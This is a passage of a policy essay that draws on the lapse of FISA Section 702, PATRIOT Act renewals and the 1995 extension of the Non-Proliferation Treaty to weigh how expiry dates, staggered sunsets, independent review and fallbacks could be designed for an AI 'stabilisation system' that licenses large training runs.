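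The lapse had very little immediate effect. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time and had last done so in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire. Companies must still hand over messages or risk fines of $250,000 a day. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for reform of the law, calculates that collection can go on until 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the new intelligence director, testified that the number of messages collected hadn't fallen substantially, according to a report by The Intercept relayed in the Banner and Backbone newsletter's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

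Some of the law's supporters wanted to renew it before January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities would take office. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reported a push to add the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Members would then have to vote against the defence budget to vote against Section 702, and reformers would get no separate vote on requiring a warrant. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the law was still lapsed in early December 2026, and the last report, from 18 November, was that negotiators hadn't decided whether to include the renewal in the bill.

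People who draft a sunset clause for a stabilisation system could learn from both manoeuvres by requiring a vote on renewal alone and fixing the period in which it has to happen. Without a fixed period, the deployers could renew a ten-year mandate in its second year, while they still had friendly governments, and the signatories of year ten would never get to vote.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

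The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has something close to a licence list. It lets a country keep nuclear weapons if it had exploded one before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to get nuclear weapons. In return, all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

Early American and Soviet drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no end date. Countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy, objected to renouncing them forever on those terms. As a compromise, the treaty would run for 25 years from 1970, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

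That conference met in New York in 1995. Some members wanted to extend the treaty for fixed periods, because each renewal would give them a chance to ask what the nuclear powers had done about disarmament. More than a hundred countries sponsored an indefinite extension, and on 11 May the conference adopted it without a vote. The countries without nuclear weapons got a stronger review every five years, a target of 1996 for a treaty banning nuclear tests, and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

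The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still isn't in force. The Middle East zone doesn't exist. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document. The 1995 decision may still have been right, because a treaty that could lapse every few years might have led more countries to build weapons as a precaution. But the members could use the deadline as leverage only once, and they gave it up for unenforceable promises.

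The first major renewals of the PATRIOT Act and the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also chances to abolish their expiry dates. A verified specification could prevent an ordinary renewal from doing this. Engineers could prove that no renewal lasts longer than, say, five years and that removing this limit requires more signatures than an ordinary renewal, but nobody could prove that the signatories would vote wisely.

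### When expiry would bring the danger back

These cases are all easier than that of a stabilisation system, because people could survive a lapse. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the end of Section 702 was clearly not "a horrific risk". He still thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could eliminate by passing an extension.

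That argument supports renewal every time, however small the risk, and with a stabilisation system the risk might not be small. If the deployers believe that the world faces a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, a year without the system means an average of 80 million deaths, which outweighs any complaint about a licence list. They will renew in 2040 and 2045 for the same reason, with the support of the companies on the list.

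If renewal needs every government's consent, an expiry date gives the most leverage to the government that fears the danger least. A government that doesn't believe in the 1% can refuse to sign until the others add a company it favours to the list. Governments that do believe in it can't credibly make the same threat. So expiry could leave a bad specification in place and make it worse at each renewal.

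The objection is very strong against a single date on which everything ends. It seems weaker when a refusal does not mean an immediate stop. In the case of Section 702, Democrats were able to refuse partly because they knew that collection would continue for about nine more months. Drafters could try to reproduce this in three ways.

Drafters could stagger expiry by giving each part of the mandate its own date. The ban on unlicensed runs above 10²⁸ operations might last fifteen years, the limit for runs between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ five, and each company's licence three. If most of the danger comes from the largest runs, the signatories could let the limit on the middle band lapse without much fear. Licensed companies would also lose their licences by default unless they reapplied, and other companies could apply on the same day. Congress treated the PATRIOT Act's powers separately, so it could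 drop three of them without losing the rest.

Giving each part of a specification its own expiry date works only if the dangers can be separated in the same way. If the same monitoring equipment detects both large and medium training runs, and ten medium runs can be combined into a large one, the rules for each size will seem essential when their dates arrive. Considering the parts separately also lets legislators make some of them permanent, as Congress did with fourteen expiring powers when it renewed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2006.

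If the deployers estimate the danger themselves, the estimate will usually favour renewal. An outside body could publish its own estimate a year before each renewal vote. Independent review has made a difference before. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk collection of phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the following year, and the expiry date helped ensure that it couldn't ignore the report indefinitely.

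Reviewing a stabilisation system would be harder, because there would be no disaster whether the system was working or unnecessary. The reviewers could complete a random sample of the blocked training runs in a sealed facility and test the resulting models. If none of 20 models was dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of blocked runs would have produced dangerous models. To get that figure below 1%, they would need about 300 runs with no dangerous models. This would be extremely expensive, and they would be deliberately building the models that the system exists to prevent.

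Reviewers also need to be secure in their jobs. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without enough members to act. The deployers of a stabilisation system would have the same motive to remove an inconvenient reviewer, so reviewers' appointments need at least as much protection as the signatories' keys.

The text could state what takes over if the signatories don't renew it. After Section 702's last orders expire, the government falls back on an older part of the surveillance law, which generally requires a court order for each target and probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The licensing system's fallback might keep the limit of 10²⁷ operations but abolish the list, so that any operator who passed a published safety inspection could train a large model.

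Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% with no system, 0.01% with the current one and 0.05% with the fallback. Refusing to renew then adds 0.04 percentage points of risk, about 25 times less than the 0.99 it would add without a fallback. The signatories could therefore credibly threaten to refuse. But refusing would still add 3.2 million expected deaths a year (0.04% of 8 billion people), so someone who counts only expected deaths would renew anyway.

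An unprepared fallback is no better than none. The engineers would need to prove that it works, test it, and keep its certificate up to date for years in case of a lapse. Supporters of the old arrangement would also have an incentive to neglect it. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, two Republican committee chairmen wrote to the government asking it to find other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. They had reason to look for an alternative, because replacing the programme with individual orders for 349,823 targets would have meant about 960 applications a day.

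The deployers shouldn't write the fallback themselves, because they could make it so bad that renewal was the only option. A citizens' panel or the governments outside the coalition could write it instead. This would also give outsiders some influence over the main specification, because the deployers would have to make the renewal fairer if the fallback was better.

davidad's own successor to the stabilisation system is the more ambitious kind of alignment that his stop-gap is supposed to buy time for. Nobody has built it, and nobody knows how long it will take. If it isn't ready when the timer runs out, the coalition will have to choose between the old specification and whatever fallback somebody thought to prepare.
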